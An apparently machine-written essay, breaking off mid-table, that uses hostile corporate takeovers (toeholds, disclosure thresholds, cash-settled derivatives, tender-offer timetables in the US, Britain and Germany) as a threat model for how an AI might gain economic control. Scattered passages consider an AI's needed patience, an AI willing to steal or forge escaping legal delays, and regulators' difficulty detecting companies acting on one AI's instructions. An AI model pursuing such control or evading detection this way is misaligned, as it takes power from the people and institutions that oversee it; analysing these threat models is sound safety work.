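# Hostile corporate takeovers as a model for how an AI might acquire economic control

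## Who controls a company, and why the length of the contest matters

A hostile takeover is an attempt to gain control of a company against the wishes of its board of directors. The bidder, usually another company or an investment fund, appeals directly to the shareholders, trying to buy their shares, win their votes, or both. *An Investor Overview of Hostile Takeovers in the United States*, a guide by the American law firm Reinhart, describes the usual sequence. The bidder starts with a tender offer, a public offer to buy shares from shareholders on stated terms for a limited time. Once it holds a majority, it votes in directors who favour the deal. The new board then approves a merger that ends the remaining shareholders' ownership in exchange for cash.

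Takeovers are also relevant to how an AI might acquire economic control, which is the power to decide how to use productive assets, such as factories or data centres, whether or not one owns them. An AI system that sought this power would have to get it from the people and institutions that hold it now, and hostile bidders regularly try to take control from boards that object. The steps and waits involved in gaining control of even one company could therefore indicate how much patience and what abilities an AI would need.

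### From a share to a seat on the board

A listed company's shares trade on a stock exchange. Each share carries a claim on the company's profits and, ordinarily, a vote, but the vote does not let shareholders run the business. More American public companies are incorporated in Delaware than in any other state, and the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* makes the board responsible for managing the company. Every board member must be a natural person, meaning a human being rather than a company or a piece of software. According to the State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way*, the board sets long-term strategy and hires and fires the executives. Some major transactions, including mergers, need approval from both the board and the shareholders.

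Shares carry votes, which shareholders use to elect directors. The directors appoint the managers and decide which mergers to put to shareholders. Someone who buys 60% of a company's shares still has to change the board before they can give orders to a plant manager, because the managers answer to the directors already in office.

Shareholders normally elect directors at the annual meeting, and Open Casebook's *DGCL Sec. 211* explains that this election is the meeting's main business. Delaware law also lets the holders of a majority of the voting shares remove directors between elections, with or without a reason. An exception applies to a staggered board, where only some of the directors, usually a third, come up for election each year. Unless the company's charter provides otherwise, shareholders can remove those directors only for cause, so even a majority owner may have to wait for the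 annual elections to replace them.

Votes do not always match shares, either. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2022) notes that each share in a Delaware company carries one vote by default, but the company's charter can change this. In 1977 the state's Supreme Court upheld a charter that gave shareholders one vote for each of their first 50 shares and one vote for every 20 shares after that, so a holder of 1,050 shares had 100 votes. *The rights of shareholders and key ownership functions*, an OECD survey of 52 jurisdictions, found that 60% of them allowed shares with different numbers of votes at the end of 2024, up from 44% in 2020. If a company's founders hold the high-vote shares, a bidder could buy most of the stock and still lose every board election.

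### What each level of ownership gives

A bidder's legal position changes at several points as its stake grows, and the percentages differ by country.

As a bidder buys more shares, it first loses secrecy. A disclosure threshold is the percentage of shares or votes at which a holder must publicly report its stake. In the United States, a holder must report once it owns more than 5% of a class of voting shares. The American markets regulator, the SEC (2023), cut the deadline from ten days to five business days for investors who seek to influence control. The threshold limits how large a stake a bidder can build unnoticed before its bid, which is called a toehold. At around the same level, a shareholder often gains the right to demand a special meeting. The OECD found that 5% was the most common minimum stake for demanding one, used in 25 of the 52 jurisdictions it covered.

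A larger stake is the blocking minority, which is big enough to defeat a proposal that needs more than a simple majority. If a decision requires two-thirds of the votes, anyone with more than one-third can stop it, and if it requires three-quarters, anyone with more than one-quarter can. Chile, for example, requires two-thirds approval for certain deals between a company and its insiders. A blocking minority gives its holder only a veto, which can be as useful to a founding family that wants to keep a bidder out as it is to the bidder.

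In most countries the next change is expensive, because a holder who passes a set stake must by law offer to buy all the remaining shares. This offer is called a mandatory bid. About half of the jurisdictions in the OECD survey set the threshold between 30% and 33%, and Britain, France, Germany and China all use 30%. Australia's threshold is 20%, Türkiye's is 50% and Chile's is two-thirds. Japan scheduled a cut from one-third to 30% for 2026. The United States has no such rule, so a bidder there can stop at any stake. Most countries with the rule also set a minimum price, often the highest price the bidder has paid in the previous three to twelve months. This makes it hard to pay a few large holders a high price for control and offer everyone else less.

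In an ordinary company, a shareholder with a majority of the votes can eventually take control. A smaller stake may be enough, because many shareholders do not vote. If 70% of the shares vote, a holder of 36% outvotes everyone else combined. The Delaware Code's conflict-of-interest rules similarly count a shareholder as controlling if it has at least one-third of the voting power and managerial authority, and the two together give it power equivalent to a majority holder's. But a 36% holder could not remove a director mid-term without other shareholders' support, because removal takes a majority of all the shares entitled to vote, including those that are not voted.

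A bidder that owns nearly all of a company can force the remaining shareholders to sell. European Union law allows this step, known as a squeeze-out, at a fair price once the bidder's stake reaches a threshold that each member state sets between 90% and 95%. American bidders reach the same result through a cash-out merger. An owner that wants to move assets freely between its companies has a good reason to own all of them, because minority shareholders can challenge deals between a company and its controlling owner. In Delaware, such a deal is safe from challenge on conflict-of-interest grounds only if disinterested directors or disinterested shareholders approve it under set conditions, or if it is fair to the company and its shareholders.

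### Hostile and friendly bids

A bid is friendly if the target's board supports it and hostile if the board opposes it. In practice the distinction is much less clear, and it depends partly on when the negotiations become public.

The main evidence comes from the economist G. William Schwert. His paper *Hostility in Takeovers* (2000) found that most deals the press described as hostile were indistinguishable from friendly ones in economic terms. An earlier draft, *Hostile Takeovers?*, applies four tests of hostility to 2,346 offers made between 1975 and 1996 for companies listed on American exchanges.

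| Test of hostility | Offers that met it | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The business press called the bid hostile | 174 of 2,346 | 7% |
| A commercial database recorded an unsolicited offer that the target's managers resisted | 300 of 1,389 | 22% |
| The bidder named a price or opened a tender offer without negotiating first | 990 of 2,346 | 42% |
| In the year before the bid, there were significant takeover rumours or a buyer disclosed that it sought control | 1,043 of 2,346 | 44% |

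The four tests of hostility agree only weakly, which suggests that hostility isn't a plain fact about a deal. The strongest correlation between any two was 0.50, between the press label and the database, and the pre-bid test correlated with the others at only 0.15 to 0.21.

Schwert's explanation starts with the private talks that often precede an announcement. If two companies argue bitterly for months and then reach a deal, the public first hears of an agreement, and the takeover looks friendly. If the talks break down instead, either side may decide that publicity would help. A bidder can use it to get shareholders to pressure the target's managers, and a target can use it to attract other buyers. The same dispute now looks hostile, though many such disputes still end in a negotiated settlement.

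The statistics mostly fit this account. Rival bidders appeared more often when a bid was hostile, as one would expect if managers resist to raise the price. The target's size and the period of the bid, both of which plausibly affect bargaining power, predicted hostility better than signs of poor management did. But offers made without negotiation were 33.8% less likely to end in a sale to anyone, other things equal. That could reflect hard bargaining or managers who wanted to keep their jobs. Schwert accepts that both happen and concludes that bargaining is the more common motive.

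This makes it hard to measure how long takeovers take, for two reasons. First, the sample depends heavily on the definition. A researcher who follows the newspapers would find 174 cases in Schwert's data, while one who counts unnegotiated bids would find 990. Second, the public record tends to start late. If a bidder negotiated in private for a year and then announced an agreed deal, the bid would appear in the data as quick and friendly, so durations counted from the first announcement probably understate the time bidders spend.

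### Where the time goes

The time a takeover takes has three parts. Legal wait is the time a rule requires, however fast the bidder works. Opponent's delay is the time that the target, rival bidders, courts or regulators add by their choices. Working time is the time the bidder needs for analysis, finance, drafting and persuasion.

In a hypothetical case, Northgate, a shipping company, wants to buy Harrow Docks, whose board has refused to talk. Northgate spends six weeks studying Harrow's accounts, arranging loans and drafting an offer. It then opens a tender offer, which American rules require it to keep open for at least 20 business days, or four weeks. Harrow's board sues to stop the purchase, and the court rules for Northgate ten weeks after the offer period ends. The contest has lasted 20 weeks, of which six went to Northgate's own work, four to the legally required wait and ten to the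 delay caused by Harrow's lawsuit. A bidder that could do all its own work instantly would still have needed 14 weeks.

Real contests are harder to divide up, partly because waits overlap. If Northgate spends the four weeks of the offer period persuading shareholders, that work adds no time to the total. Some delays also have more than one cause. Reinhart describes a Delaware statute that bars a shareholder who reaches 15% from merging with the target for three years, unless the board and two-thirds of the other shares approve or another exemption applies. The statute sets the length of the delay, but the target's board has a large say in whether the bidder must wait.

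The mix changes over the three phases of a contest. In private preparation, the bidder chooses a target, values it, arranges financing and perhaps buys a toehold or approaches the board in confidence. Most of this is working time, and the bidder largely sets the pace. The public contest begins when the bid or the bidder's intention becomes known. From then on, legal clocks run and opponents can respond. In the Netherlands, for example, the announcement of an offer starts the timelines of the national decree on takeover bids, according to *Netherlands Public M&A*, a guide by the Dutch law firm AKD. In the closing phase, the bidder pays for the shares, installs its directors and buys out the remaining shareholders.

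Signs of a bid often become public during the private phase. In 44% of Schwert's cases, rumours or a disclosed wish for control came before the first formal bid, so many targets had some warning and some time to prepare.

### Why takeovers

Hostile takeovers are better documented than most other seizures of control. American bidders must file documents with a regulator when they pass the disclosure threshold and when they open a tender offer, so the main public steps have dates, and researchers can often trace a delay to the rule or person that caused it. Takeover offers are also more common than coups and revolutions. Schwert's 2,346 offers come from a single country over 22 years.

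The length of these contests matters because a bidder has to keep working towards a goal that may be months or years away. An AI in the same position would need the skills to complete each step and a planning horizon (how far ahead it plans and values outcomes) long enough to make the wait worthwhile.

The comparison may mislead because a corporate bidder generally obeys the law. It keeps its offer open for the required 20 business days and accepts a court's ruling when it loses. An AI willing to steal, forge or threaten might face none of these delays.

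## Buying a stake before and after disclosure

Before announcing an offer, a bidder can buy some of the target's shares on the stock exchange, a stake known as a toehold. The bidder does not need permission from the target's board and does not have to disclose the purchase at first. Buying early has clear financial advantages, but most bidders start with no shares. A toehold can turn the board against them, and the law requires them to disclose a large one.

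### Why a bidder would buy first

The simplest reason to buy shares quietly before making an offer is price. Betton, Eckbo and Thorburn found in *Merger Negotiations and the Toehold Puzzle* (2008) that first offers for American companies averaged 44.5% more than the share price about two months earlier. Suppose Northgate wants to buy Harrow Docks, which has ten million shares trading at $10. If Northgate quietly buys one million of them at that price and then offers $14 for the rest, it saves $4 million. If a rival wins with an offer of $15, Northgate can sell its shares for a profit of $5 million, which may cover the cost of its failed bid.

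A toehold also helps with the free-rider problem, which the economists Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart described in 1980. Suppose Northgate would run the docks better, raising the value of each Harrow share from $10 to $13. It offers $12 a share, so every shareholder would gain if the bid succeeded. But each small shareholder knows that their few shares will not decide the outcome. If the bid fails, they still have a share worth $10 either way. If it succeeds, a share they kept is worth $13, while a share they sold brought in only $12. The shareholders therefore all keep their shares, and the bid fails.

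They would sell only for $13. At that price, the sellers would receive the full value of the improvement, leaving Northgate none of it to pay its lawyers and bankers.

In 1986 Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny showed how a large existing shareholder can get around this. Northgate makes no profit on the shares it buys at $13, but it gains $3 on each share it already bought at $10. If a is the toehold as a fraction of the company, G is the increase in the company's value and c is the cost of making the bid, the bidder's profit is aG − c, so the bid is worth making only if a is greater than c/G. For Harrow, G is $30 million, so if the bid costs $2 million, Northgate needs a toehold of more than 6.7%.

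This is a partial answer because Northgate must be able to buy the toehold at close to the old price. Shareholders who knew its plans would want $13 for those shares too. The problem is also milder in practice than in theory. A pension fund with 4% of the shares knows that its decision can affect the outcome, and a bidder that wins a majority can use a cash-out merger to force the remaining shareholders to sell. Bidders without toeholds therefore sometimes succeed.

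### How a toehold changes the bidding

Betton and colleagues model a takeover in two stages. The bidder first invites the target's managers to negotiate a merger. Whether they accept or refuse, the bidder then faces one rival in an auction. A friendly agreement doesn't prevent the auction, because Delaware case law obliges a board to consider better offers until the shareholders approve the deal. Successful first bidders in their data waited an average of five months for approval, which gave rivals plenty of time to bid.

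If the managers refuse, the bidder makes a hostile offer. The bidder values the target at v, already owns a fraction a of it, and loses r to the target's resistance. The rival's valuation is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, where 0 is the share price before the contest. The higher bidder wins and pays the loser's bid.

The bidder's best bid, p, comes from asking what it would gain by bidding slightly more:

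- If the rival's limit is right at p, the extra amount turns a loss into a win. The bidder gets a company worth v − r to it, at a price of p, so it gains v − r − p.
- If the rival's limit is higher than p, which has a probability of 1 − p, the rival still wins but pays slightly more for the bidder's toehold. This is worth a(1 − p).

The bidder should keep raising its bid until the two add up to zero. Solving v − r − p + a(1 − p) = 0 gives

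p = (v + a − r) / (1 + a).

For a bidder that values the target at 0.6, the formula gives these results:

| Toehold (a) | Cost of resistance (r) | Best bid (p) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.58 |

With a 20% toehold, the bidder offers more than the company is worth to it, because a higher bid makes the rival pay more for the bidder's shares if the rival wins. In this model the bid equals the chance of beating the rival, so the toehold raises that chance from 60% to 67%. A resistance cost of 0.1 outweighs this advantage, and the bidder would need a 25% toehold to bring its bid back to 0.60.

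### Why the best toehold is either zero or large

A toehold can provoke resistance from the target's managers, which makes it less useful. Managers lose benefits such as status and independence if a hostile bidder wins, so they may look for a white knight, a friendlier buyer that would let them stay. They may resist a toehold because it makes the first bidder more aggressive and so reduces the white knight's chances.

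The managers in the model also care about getting a good price for the shares, so whether they negotiate with a bidder depends on how much they would lose personally. Those with little to lose will negotiate with any bidder, those with a great deal to lose will refuse every bidder, and those in between will negotiate with a bidder that owns no shares but refuse one that has a toehold.

A bidder facing managers of this middle kind does badly with a small toehold. If they refuse, the bidder bears the cost of their resistance and loses the chance of a termination fee, which a target often promises to pay if it backs out of an agreed merger. The toehold has to be large enough to make up for both.

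For the same bidder, with v = 0.6 and r = 0.1, a friendly approach without a toehold or termination fee has an expected profit of v²/2, or 0.18. A hostile bid has an expected profit of (v + a − r)²/(2(1 + a)), which is 0.14 with a toehold of 5% and 0.20 with a toehold of 20%. The two approaches are equally profitable at a toehold of about 14%. With a termination fee of 0.02 and a 30% chance that every bid fails, the break-even toehold rises to about 21%, because the bidder still receives the fee if every bid fails but makes no profit on the toehold.

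Betton and colleagues compared the model with 10,806 contests for American listed companies between 1973 and 2002. They estimated each first bidder's break-even toehold, which averaged 9%.

| | All first bids | Friendly | Hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bidder had a toehold | 13% | 11% | 50% |
| Bidder bought shares in the last six months before the bid | 3% | 2% | 15% |
| Average size, where there was a toehold | 20% | 22% | 11% |
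| First bidder won | 67% | 68% | 34% |

Most bidders had no toehold, and those that did usually had a substantial one. Toeholds were also rarer where the estimated break-even point was higher, consistent with the model. The high rate of toeholds in hostile bids fits the model too, because a bidder that expects the managers to refuse regardless has no goodwill to lose by buying one. Its toehold also doesn't need to reach a minimum size, which may explain why hostile toeholds were smaller than friendly ones.

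The figures have weaknesses. They count a toehold as zero if the sources did not record one, and many bidders in friendly talks sign agreements not to buy shares, which would lower the 3% figure. The data also stop in 2002, by which time both toeholds and hostile bids had become much less common. The share of first bidders with a toehold fell from 22% before 1990 to 7% from 1990 onwards.

Toeholds may also be rare because buying shares pushes up their price and makes the eventual bid more expensive. *Markup Pricing Revisited* (2008), by the same economists (Betton, Eckbo and Thorburn), tested this on 7,522 contests from 1980 to 2002. For each dollar the target's share price rose in the two months before a bid, the first offer was about 80 cents higher. But after the economists allowed for differences between bidders that bought shares in those months and bidders that did not, the purchases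 did not raise the total premium. They did make the bidder more likely to win. The target managers' reaction therefore looks like a better explanation than the effect on the price.

Among the toehold bidders whose purchases Betton and colleagues could date, 91% already owned shares six months before the bid. Counting from the first offer therefore often leaves out at least half a year in which the eventual bidder was a shareholder. Early ownership doesn't prove that a bidder had planned a takeover all along, because some may have been ordinary investors that decided to bid much later.

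### When a stake becomes public

An American investor seeking influence must file a Schedule 13D once it passes 5% of a company's shares. The filing identifies the investor, the source of its money and its plans for the company. The SEC's *Modernization of Beneficial Ownership Reporting* (2023) set the deadline at five business days. This took effect in February 2024 and replaced a ten-day deadline dating from 1968. After filing, the investor must report any material change within two business days, including the purchase of another 1% of the shares, under the current rule in the eCFR, *Filing of amendments to Schedules 13D or 13G*.

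The five-day deadline still applied in 2026. The SEC's spring 2026 agenda, as summarised by the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026), listed many planned changes for public companies, but none to this deadline.

British and German rules require disclosure at lower stakes. A holder of shares in a British company must report at 3% and again at every further percentage point, normally within two trading days. The company must then publish the information by the end of the next trading day. European Union law sets its first threshold at 5%, and Germany added one at 3% in 2007. A German holder has four trading days to report, and the company has up to three more to publish. Someone who reaches 10% of a German company must also explain their aims and the source of their money within 20 trading days.

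| | United States | Britain | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | 5% | 3%, then every 1% | 3%, 5%, then every 5 points to 30%, then 50% and 75% |
| Time to report | Five business days | Two trading days | Four trading days |
| Derivatives that pay out only in cash | Usually do not count towards the 5% | Count with shares | Count from 5% |
| Mandatory bid | None | 30% | 30% |

Unlike legal waits such as the 20 business days of a tender offer, these filing deadlines limit how long a bidder can keep its stake secret. Until the report is due, the bidder can usually keep buying, although a large purchase may first need clearance from the competition authorities. Working fast is therefore an advantage here, whereas most takeover rules remove that advantage.

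### Derivatives, groups and the 30% limit

A bidder can prepare a larger stake than it reports by using derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the price of a share. Under a cash-settled derivative, a bank pays the bidder if the share price rises, and the bidder pays the bank if it falls. The bidder gets no shares or votes, but the bank usually buys the shares to protect itself against a price rise. When the contract ends, the bank has a strong reason to sell them, and the bidder is the obvious buyer.

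In 2008 Schaeffler, a family-owned German maker of bearings, secretly built a large position in Continental, a much larger maker of car parts. It owned less than 3% of Continental's shares but had cash-settled contracts on about 28% more. Germany's financial regulator found that Schaeffler had not broken the disclosure rules of the time. German rules have covered such contracts since 2012. A bidder can still use them to build a stake, as the Italian bank UniCredit did at Commerzbank, but it must disclose a large position.

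American rules are looser. The SEC proposed in 2022 to treat some holders of cash-settled derivatives as owners of the shares, but dropped the idea in its final rule. It explained instead that existing law may already treat them as owners in some situations, such as when the contract gives them power over how the bank votes. The final rule also makes clear that anyone who files a Schedule 13D must list every derivative linked to the company's shares. A bidder with 4% of the shares and a cash-settled contract on another 6% may therefore have nothing to report, but if it buys another 2% in shares, it has to reveal the contract too.

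Splitting the purchases among friends does not legally avoid the threshold. American law treats investors who act together to buy, hold, vote or sell a company's shares as a group and adds up their holdings, so three funds with 2% each and a shared plan have 6% and must file. Concerted action is enough to form a group, even without a written contract, according to the National Law Review. Jenner & Block's *SEC Amends Schedules 13D and 13G Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rules* states that once a group exists, a purchase by any member counts as a purchase by all of them. The same reasoning would apply to three companies that traded on one AI system's instructions, though a regulator would have difficulty finding out that they had.

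In Britain and Germany, reaching 30% of the votes also triggers a mandatory bid, and here too the law adds up the votes of investors who act together. The British rules count derivatives towards the 30%, while the German rules generally leave out contracts that pay only in cash. In Britain the mandatory bid must be in cash, or include a cash option, at no less than the highest price the bidder paid in the previous 12 months. In Germany the minimum is the highest price the bidder paid in the previous six months or the average market price of the previous three, whichever is higher.

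A bidder can avoid having to make a mandatory offer by stopping just below 30%, which may already be enough to win most votes at a poorly attended meeting. In Germany, a bidder that passes 30% through a voluntary offer to all shareholders does not have to make a mandatory one either. It can make the voluntary offer at the lowest legal price, collect the few shares that people are willing to sell, and then buy more on the market without making another offer. This is much harder in Britain, because a voluntary offer normally fails unless the bidder ends up with more than 50% of the votes.

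### How much investors buy before they file

An American investor that crosses 5% on Monday has until the following Monday to file, and could in principle buy another 10% in the meantime. The best evidence on whether investors do this comes from activist hedge funds, which buy minority stakes and press managers to change how they run the company. These funds have different aims from a hostile bidder, but they face the same filing rule.

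*Pre-Disclosure Accumulations by Activist Investors* (Bebchuk, Brav and colleagues, 2013) examined about 2,000 filings that such funds made between 1994 and 2007, when the deadline was ten days. About 45% of the funds filed between the eighth and tenth day, and roughly another 10% filed late. But the median fund reported a stake of only 6.3%, and three-quarters reported 8.8% or less. Funds that waited longer did not report larger stakes. The median was 7.4% for those that filed within a day of crossing the threshold and 6.2% for those that took eight to ten days.

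Most of the buying seems to have happened at once. On the day a fund crossed 5%, trading in the target's shares was about 400% higher than normal, and it fell back quickly after the next day. Bebchuk and colleagues suggest that a fund may wait just below 5% until it finds someone selling a large block, then cross the threshold by buying it. But they measured all trading in the target's shares, so they could only infer when the funds bought.

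The SEC's staff later looked at the funds' own purchases, using the lists of recent trades that investors must include in a Schedule 13D. The staff covered 2,370 filings made between 2011 and 2021. The SEC reports that about 80% of the investors had bought their whole stake within five business days of crossing the threshold. About 97% had bought at least nine-tenths of it by then, and only 16 of the 2,370 had bought less than three-quarters. The shorter deadline would have made little difference to most of them.

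Buying before disclosure may matter more to a hostile bidder than to an activist. Activists can succeed with 6% if they persuade other shareholders to support them, while a bidder wants to own the company and gains from every share it can buy cheaply. A small sample of filings from June 2011 offers slight support for this. Bebchuk and colleagues found that investors other than activist hedge funds held a median stake of 20%, and some of these investors were seeking control. But many of the stakes came from privately negotiated purchases or from debt that the holder converted into shares, so they are poor evidence of what a bidder could buy on the open market in a few days.

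Some bidders have also announced their offer before the ten days were up. In Betton and colleagues' study of purchases shortly before a bid, first bidders held 146 stakes, and in 101 of those cases the public learned of the stake on the same day as the bid. These bidders were ready to go public before the deadline, so it didn't affect how long they kept their plans secret.

### The dispute over the deadline

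The campaign to shorten the window began in 2011, when Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz, a New York law firm that often defends companies against takeovers, asked the SEC to cut it to one day. The firm argued that because computers let investors trade huge numbers of shares in seconds, the 1968 rule now allowed them to build large stakes in secret. It also argued that shareholders who sold during the ten days got too low a price because they did not know about the major buyer.

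The first argument has not held up well. Bebchuk and colleagues found no increase in the size of the stakes that activists disclosed between 1994 and 2007. The SEC reviewed research covering 1985 to 2018, along with its staff's own figures, and found no meaningful change in the average stake. Faster trading may have helped buyers, but it also gave other traders and the target companies better tools for spotting them. Since three decades of rapid improvement in trading technology did not lead to larger hidden stakes, an AI that was simply better at trading might not be able to build a much larger stake before disclosure.

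The second argument is harder to dismiss because it doesn't depend on any change over time. People who sell in the window do miss out on a price rise. But Bebchuk and colleagues point out that share prices rose about 6% more than expected in the 40 days around when an activist crossed 5% ownership. If earlier disclosure made activism less profitable, there would be fewer activists, and all shareholders would lose some of those gains. They also worried that earlier warning would help managers block further purchases.

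The SEC accepted part of this reasoning. It agreed that an investor needs some period of secrecy because of the free-rider problem, since otherwise it might not earn enough to pay for its research and campaign. But the SEC also expected a shorter window to improve prices, make trading cheaper, and leave less time for people who had heard about a campaign to profit from it. It first proposed five calendar days, then settled on five business days, which is usually a full week. The compromise probably cost activists little, because few investors were still buying after that point. Its effect on hostile bidders remains unclear because the staff did not study them separately.

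### Secrecy and size

A company's executives may guess that someone is building a stake long before the filing, because they know when nothing in the business could explain a sudden demand for its shares. *Trading Ahead of Barbarians' Arrival at the Gate* (2024) presents evidence that executives notice activists' purchases sooner than other traders do, and respond by holding on to their own shares. They profit from the price rise and keep their votes for the coming fight.

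Activists sometimes deliberately leak their plans to other investors before filing. The CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Shining a Light on Strategically Leaked Plans of Activist Investors* (2020) describes a study of institutions that knew about a filing in advance. An activist that tips off sympathetic funds lets them buy before the price jumps, and gains their votes in return. This can be risky because, under SEC guidance, an investor who leaks a coming filing to get others to buy may have formed a group with them.

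Even a bidder that keeps its secret has to find enough sellers. Suppose 60,000 of Harrow's ten million shares trade on a normal day, and Northgate can buy a fifth of them, or 12,000, without moving the price. It needs about 42 trading days, or two months, to reach 5%. In the five business days before it has to file, it buys another 60,000 shares and gets to 5.6%, still short of the 6.7% it needs to cover the cost of its bid. A faster computer would not help much, since the limit is the number of shares for sale at $10. Northgate could make up the difference by buying a block of 107,000 shares from a large shareholder, which may be why real funds so often cross the threshold with one big purchase.

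If no such seller turns up, Northgate must buy the rest in public. If the price jumps to $12 when it files, each further share brings a gain of $1 instead of $3, and Northgate needs a total stake of 8.8% to break even. If Harrow were a British company, Northgate would have to report soon after passing 3%, and by the same calculation its break-even stake would be 13.5%.

A bidder that can buy fewer shares in secret needs a larger total stake, which takes longer to build while the target can see the purchases. Harrow's board could use that time to adopt a poison pill, which dilutes any shareholder whose stake passes a set limit, and stop Northgate before its toehold was large enough to pay for the bid.

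## Tender offers and regulatory approval

A bidder that cannot find enough sellers on the stock exchange can make a tender offer to all shareholders at once. American rules set how long the offer must stay open, and merger-control law can prevent the bidder from taking the shares until government agencies have examined the deal. Even a buyer with every document ready and the target's agreement normally needs 16 days to close, while a hostile bidder needs at least 26 and usually far more.

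### From filing to payment

Northgate opens its offer for Harrow Docks by filing a Schedule TO with the SEC and sending a copy to Harrow. The filing must include the terms, the source of Northgate's money, its past dealings with Harrow and its plans for the company, according to Reinhart. Northgate may announce the offer before it files. According to FindLaw's *SEC Adopts New Merger & Acquisition Rules*, the SEC used to require bidders to file within five business days of the announcement but dropped that limit. Instead, it bans bidders from announcing an offer unless they intend to make it and reasonably believe they will have the money.

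The bidder must also stop its toehold purchases once it announces the offer. Until the offer expires, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Prohibiting purchases outside of a tender offer* allows the bidder to buy shares only through the offer.

Harrow's board has ten business days to respond publicly. It can recommend the offer, reject it, stay neutral or explain that it is unable to take a position. Whichever it chooses, the offer must stay open for at least 20 business days, counting the launch day.

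If Northgate launches on Monday 3 August 2026, the offer can end as early as midnight on Friday 28 August. If Northgate changes the price or the percentage of shares it wants, it must keep the offer open for at least ten business days from the announcement. A price increase on Wednesday 26 August would extend the offer to Wednesday 9 September, since Labor Day is not a business day. The same increase on 10 August would add no time, because more than ten business days would still be left.

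Three other rules govern how Northgate treats the people who accept:

- Shareholders can withdraw their shares at any time while the offer is open. If holders of 60% have accepted by Thursday and a rival offers more on Friday, they can all leave.
- If Northgate wants only part of the company and too many people accept, it must buy the same fraction from each. With an offer for 5.1 million shares and 8.5 million tendered, it buys 60% of what each holder put in.
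- The offer must be open to every holder of that class of shares, and everyone receives the highest price that anyone receives in it.

When the offer ends, the bidder must promptly pay for the shares or return them. SEC staff have read "promptly" as within three days, according to *How do Acquirers Choose between Mergers and Tender Offers?* (Offenberg and Pirinsky, 2015). In practice the bidder has to arrange all its finance in advance, while a buyer in an ordinary merger can often raise the money after signing. Northgate may also add a second period of at least three business days for shareholders who did not tender in the first, and they cannot withdraw their shares once tendered.

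A merger then removes the shareholders who did not sell. If the target's board has signed a merger agreement, Delaware law can let the bidder complete this step without a shareholder vote once it owns enough shares to have won that vote. The offer and the merger can then close almost together. On 9 February 2026, for example, the biotechnology investor XOMA Royalty announced that it had completed both its tender offer for Generation Bio and its acquisition of the whole company (1stOncology, *XOMA Royalty Announces Closing of Tender Offer and Completed Acquisition*, 2026). A hostile bidder has no such agreement, so it must either acquire 90% of the shares, which lets it merge without the target board's approval, or replace the board first.

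### What the waiting replaced

Before 1968, federal law barely regulated cash tender offers. A buyer could offer to buy a limited number of shares, first come, first served, and close the offer within days. Shareholders had to decide quickly, often without knowing who the buyer was or what it planned.

Such an offer could succeed even if no shareholder liked it. Suppose Harrow's shares trade at $10, and a buyer offers $9 for the first 5.1 million. Shareholders expect this buyer to run the docks for its own benefit, which would leave the remaining shares worth $8. If the offer fails, the buyer returns the shares, which are still worth $10. If it succeeds, those who sold have $9 a share and those who refused have shares worth $8. Each shareholder therefore does best to sell early, although they would all be better off if everyone refused. This is the free-rider problem in reverse. Real offers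 were normally above the market price, so the usual harm was that shareholders gained less than they might have by waiting.

Congress responded with the Williams Act. vLex's *Tender Offer Regulation and Risk of Liability* describes the Act's purpose as full disclosure for shareholders and an equal chance for the bidder and the managers to present their cases. The original Act required pro-rata purchases only for shares tendered in the first ten days, and it let shareholders withdraw their shares only in the first seven days and again after 60 days. It set no general minimum length for an offer, and the SEC added one of 20 business days in 1979. In 1986 the SEC extended withdrawal rights to the whole offer and required offers to be open to all holders.

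The delay can make takeovers more expensive. In 1980 the economists Gregg Jarrell and Michael Bradley found that the average premium in cash tender offers had risen from 32% before the Act to 53% after it. Shareholders who received an offer did better, but Jarrell and Bradley argued that the higher price also discouraged bids that would have improved badly run companies. Their before-and-after comparison can't rule out other changes in the market as the cause, but the delay plausibly raised prices by giving rival bidders more time to appear.

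Regulators can also shorten the wait. In April 2026 an SEC order cut the minimum to ten business days for some all-cash offers, partly to "better reflect technological advancements" (SEC, 2026). Hostile bids do not qualify, because the buyer must have a negotiated agreement with the target. SEC staff can change or withdraw the order if problems appear.

The SEC's order speeds up some tender offers but leaves rival bidders much less time to make a better offer, according to WilmerHale's *SEC Exemptive Order Authorizes Accelerated Tender Offers* (2026). Willkie's *SEC Hits Fast-Forward Button on Certain Equity Tender Offers* (2026) adds that shareholders have less time to respond, so the shorter period could be a poor fit for companies with many small investors. The 20-day minimum exists for shareholders' benefit, so it is no less necessary when a bidder can move faster. If most shareholders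 came to rely on AI systems that could judge an offer in minutes, the case for 20 days would weaken, but a hostile bidder would still have to keep its offer open that long unless the SEC changed the rule.

### The British and German timetables

American law sets a minimum length for an offer but no maximum, whereas Britain sets both. A bidder in the United States can therefore extend its offer for months while it sues the target or campaigns to replace the board.

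Once a possible bidder for a British company is publicly identified, it has 28 days to announce a firm offer or withdraw. If it withdraws, it generally cannot bid for six months. The Takeover Panel, which administers these rules, normally extends the deadline if the target's board asks, but a board that opposes the bid has little reason to ask.

After announcing a firm offer, the bidder has another 28 days to publish the full offer document. It cannot publish in the first 14 of those days without the target board's consent, which gives the target of a hostile bid time to prepare its defence. The offer must then stay open for at least 21 days. The bidder can raise its price until day 46 after publication, and normally has until day 60 to win enough acceptances and meet its other conditions. If the offer fails, the bidder usually cannot bid for the target again for a year.

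The three limits of 28, 28 and 60 days add up to 116 days. The Panel can pause the timetable if an important regulatory approval is outstanding, and a rival bid normally puts both bidders on the later timetable. Apart from these exceptions, a bidder cannot wear down a British board by keeping one offer open, though it can bid again after a year.

In Germany, a bidder that announces its decision to make an offer has four weeks to send an offer document to BaFin, the financial regulator. BaFin can allow up to four more weeks if the bid crosses borders or requires the bidder to issue new shares. It reviews the document within ten working days and can take another five. The bidder then gives shareholders between four and ten weeks to accept. If the bidder improves the offer in the last two weeks of that period, shareholders get two more weeks.

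German shareholders who refused an offer get two more weeks to accept it after the bidder publishes the result, unless the offer fell short of a minimum level of acceptance the bidder set. This addresses the pressure in the $9 example, because a shareholder who wants the bid to fail can refuse at first and still sell at the offer price if it succeeds. Pro-rata purchases help less, because they remove the reward for selling early but leave a reason to sell. In Britain, a successful offer must also stay open for at least another 14 days. In the United States, the bidder chooses whether to offer the extra period.

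### Approvals from governments

Even if enough shareholders accept a tender offer, government review can prevent the bidder from buying the shares. Several kinds of review can apply, depending on the size of the deal, the bidder's nationality and the target's business.

| Review | What starts the clock | Basic wait | Who can extend it |
|---|---|---|---|
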